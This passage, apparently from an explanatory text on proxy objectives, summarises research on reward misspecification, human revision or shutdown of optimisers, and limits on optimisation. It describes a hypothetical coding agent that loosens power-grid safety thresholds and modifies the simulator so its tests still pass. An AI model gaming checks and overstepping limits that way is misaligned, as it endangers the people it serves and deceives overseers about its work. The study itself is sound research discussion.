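Liu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks in which they knew the true reward. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy rewards speed where the true reward concerns commuting time. They compared it with ORPO, the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which trains on a single proxy and also penalises χ². Higher numbers are better:

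| Task | True reward: reference policy | True reward: ORPO | True reward: robust method | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose (thousands for true reward) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
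| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The worst-case scores use a separate scale, on which the reference policy scores zero, and leave out behaviour that the reference policy never showed. The robust method has the better worst case in all five tasks, as expected, because it was trained for that. Measured by the true reward, ORPO did better in three tasks, but in the pandemic task it ended up below the reference policy and the robust method did not. The robust method therefore trades a somewhat lower reward in many cases for protection in a bad one. All five of its own worst cases are still below zero, so the formula doesn't rule out a result worse than the reference policy.

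A second version of the method can be used when designers can list the features that the true reward depends on. It considers only rewards that are weighted sums of those features. This version earned a higher true reward than the general version in both tasks tested. In the traffic task, its worst case was an improvement of 0.20 when calculated over the listed features, but a loss of 0.12 when calculated over the features of the true reward, which included one missing from the list. Leaving out a feature can therefore still lead to harm, even when the method allows for uncertainty about all the others.

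The method also depends heavily on r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in the traffic task, from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a higher true reward than the reference policy. They chose 0.3 by its worst-case score, without using the true reward, but they say there is no principled way to choose r. Among other options, they suggest estimating it from a sample of behaviour for which people supply the true reward. If 100 independent examples gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 0.34 to 0.63. That range includes 0.4, which worked in the traffic task, and 0.5 and 0.6, which did not.

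### Changing the criterion as the search proceeds

All these methods keep the designers' original criterion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use their model of omitted attributes to examine what happens if people restrict the optimiser's side effects or revise the proxy during optimisation.

An impact limit requires the optimiser to leave every attribute omitted from the proxy unchanged. If the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. But the limit can prevent all improvement. The recommendation service from the chapter on omitted variables starts with its whole budget in use. If diversity and well-being must stay at 7, revenue and engagement can't both rise from 1, and utility stays at 16 although 20 is possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that it is difficult to make a system avoid affecting a large set of attributes that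 nobody has listed.

Alternatively, a person can check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimiser off. Without further assumptions, the best guaranteed result comes from switching the optimiser off immediately, because it could raise its score by destroying a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the next check.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as it needs to for its gains elsewhere. The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

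sensitivity = extra utility from a small increase ÷ extra budget that the increase uses

Close enough to the current state, every gain in this proxy also raises true utility (their Theorem 3). In the recommendation service, an attribute with value x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' original proxy is the right one to begin with. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the optimiser.

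Combining the two ideas can work even better. At each step, the person lets the optimiser trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and holds the others fixed. In the example, trading revenue against diversity brings both to 5 and utility to 18. Trading engagement against well-being then brings utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best possible state if each attribute's returns diminish in a suitable way.

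This is difficult for the person. The designers left well-being out because it was extremely hard to measure, but the person must now know how its sensitivity compares with that of revenue, and notice when the order changes. The optimiser must also move slowly compared with the time between checks. Otherwise the service could pass its best state and lose all its gains before anyone could react. The optimiser must not interfere with people's ability to change the proxy or switch the optimiser off.

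Revising the criterion works best when harm shows early and people can undo it. A mechanic who inspects the pump every week may notice a hot bearing in time to correct the criterion, but not if the bearing fails within an hour.

### Limiting what the optimiser can do

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a fixed criterion that scores only outcomes tends to lead to catastrophe when the system is sufficiently capable. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. It is scored on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most power cuts come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and changes the simulator so the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but there are too many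 possible tricks to list in advance.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the information that designers must put into a safe criterion:

bits needed ≥ D/p

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the lowest acceptable value, and the other with a probability slightly above the average value that results from optimising an arbitrary criterion. D is divided by p because a safe outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it, so the criterion must identify roughly 1/p safe outcomes for the agent to be able to reach one. If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits, and if p is one in a million, the designers must supply at least 4 million bits.

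That is only half a megabyte, and designers can easily supply more. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes because they treat an outcome as a complete record of what the coding agent will observe, and such a record might take terabytes to describe. D is that large only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes about that much information. If one outcome in a trillion were safe, 40 bits would be enough.

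The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value. They argue that the amount of information is still prohibitive, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. Suppose instead that "the lights stay on" covers ten million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The probability that at least one is attainable is then more than 99.99 per cent, and 1/p falls from a million to about 1.

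The theorem is therefore convincing for values that have almost no pattern, but people's values have a great deal of it. It also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its criterion and that nobody revises the criterion. Marklund and colleagues themselves suggest that learning people's preferences during use could reduce how much designers must specify beforehand.

Their more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with a KL penalty that keeps it close to a baseline. The baseline consists of the policies that do best on average when nobody knows anything about the environment or the designers' wishes. If some baseline policies can turn out better than others, then however few bits the designers can supply, some criterion and some strength of optimisation will make the agent do better than the baseline. This is because, when optimisation is very weak, the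 change in true value is proportional to the covariance between the proxy and the true value across the baseline policies, so any positively correlated proxy helps at first.

But the theorem proves only that a suitable criterion and strength exist. It doesn't give designers a method for finding them, and it would hold even if the improvement were tiny. The theorem alone is therefore not enough to support the claim that the right limit yields valuable outcomes.

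### What a limit costs

Limits that keep a search near familiar solutions also exclude good unfamiliar ones. If NASA's engineers had used a quantiliser based on the antennas people normally draw, it would almost certainly never have returned the crooked wire they sent into space. They could safely run an unrestricted search because they could build the result and measure it before launch. Without such a test, designers have to give up some solutions like the antenna to avoid ones like the pump.

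Designers also have to choose how strongly to limit the search without knowing where the proxy fails. In the three-answer example, the quantiliser does worse than no search when q is below 6.4 per cent, because the model writes C 2 per cent of the time. If it wrote C only 0.2 per cent of the time, and A and B equally often otherwise, q could fall to 0.66 per cent before this happened. A small sample of ordinary answers would probably contain no C in either case, so the designer could not tell which limit was safe.
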